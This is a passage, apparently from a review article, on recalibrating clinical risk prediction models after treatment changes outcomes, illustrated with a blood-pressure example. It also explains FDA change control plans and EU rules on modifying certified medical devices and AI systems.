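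Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that teams who judge a model only by its accuracy may withdraw a policy that was helping patients. Published guidance offers little help with this. Binuya and colleagues reviewed 70 guidance papers and found no caveats about updating a model when its use has led high-risk patients to receive very effective treatment.

One approach is to estimate the risk without treatment, which is the quantity the decision depends on. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* gives the example of a woman with raised blood pressure, whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 17.25% without blood pressure drugs and 12.79% with them. Outcomes in treated patients can then be compared with the risk on treatment, so that the drug's benefit is not mistaken for overprediction. The method needs a sound estimate of the drug's effect, and it must avoid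 the double counting described earlier. Once the woman's blood pressure has fallen on treatment, the same model estimates her untreated risk at only 14.96%.

Hospitals that already withhold the model's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients, as a way of monitoring drift, can also recalibrate on those patients.

### Rules for changing a marketed model

In the United States, a company that sells a prediction model as a medical device needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Changing the model's intercept may qualify, because it changes which patients the software flags at a fixed threshold. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed a company to describe the changes it expects to make in a predetermined change control plan when it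 first applies. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, made final in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A developer who expects drift can therefore include recalibration in the plan.

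The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to get approval for changes that could affect the safety or performance of a device whose technical documentation has been certified. The approval comes from the notified body, the independent organization that issued the certificate. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to the American plan. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.
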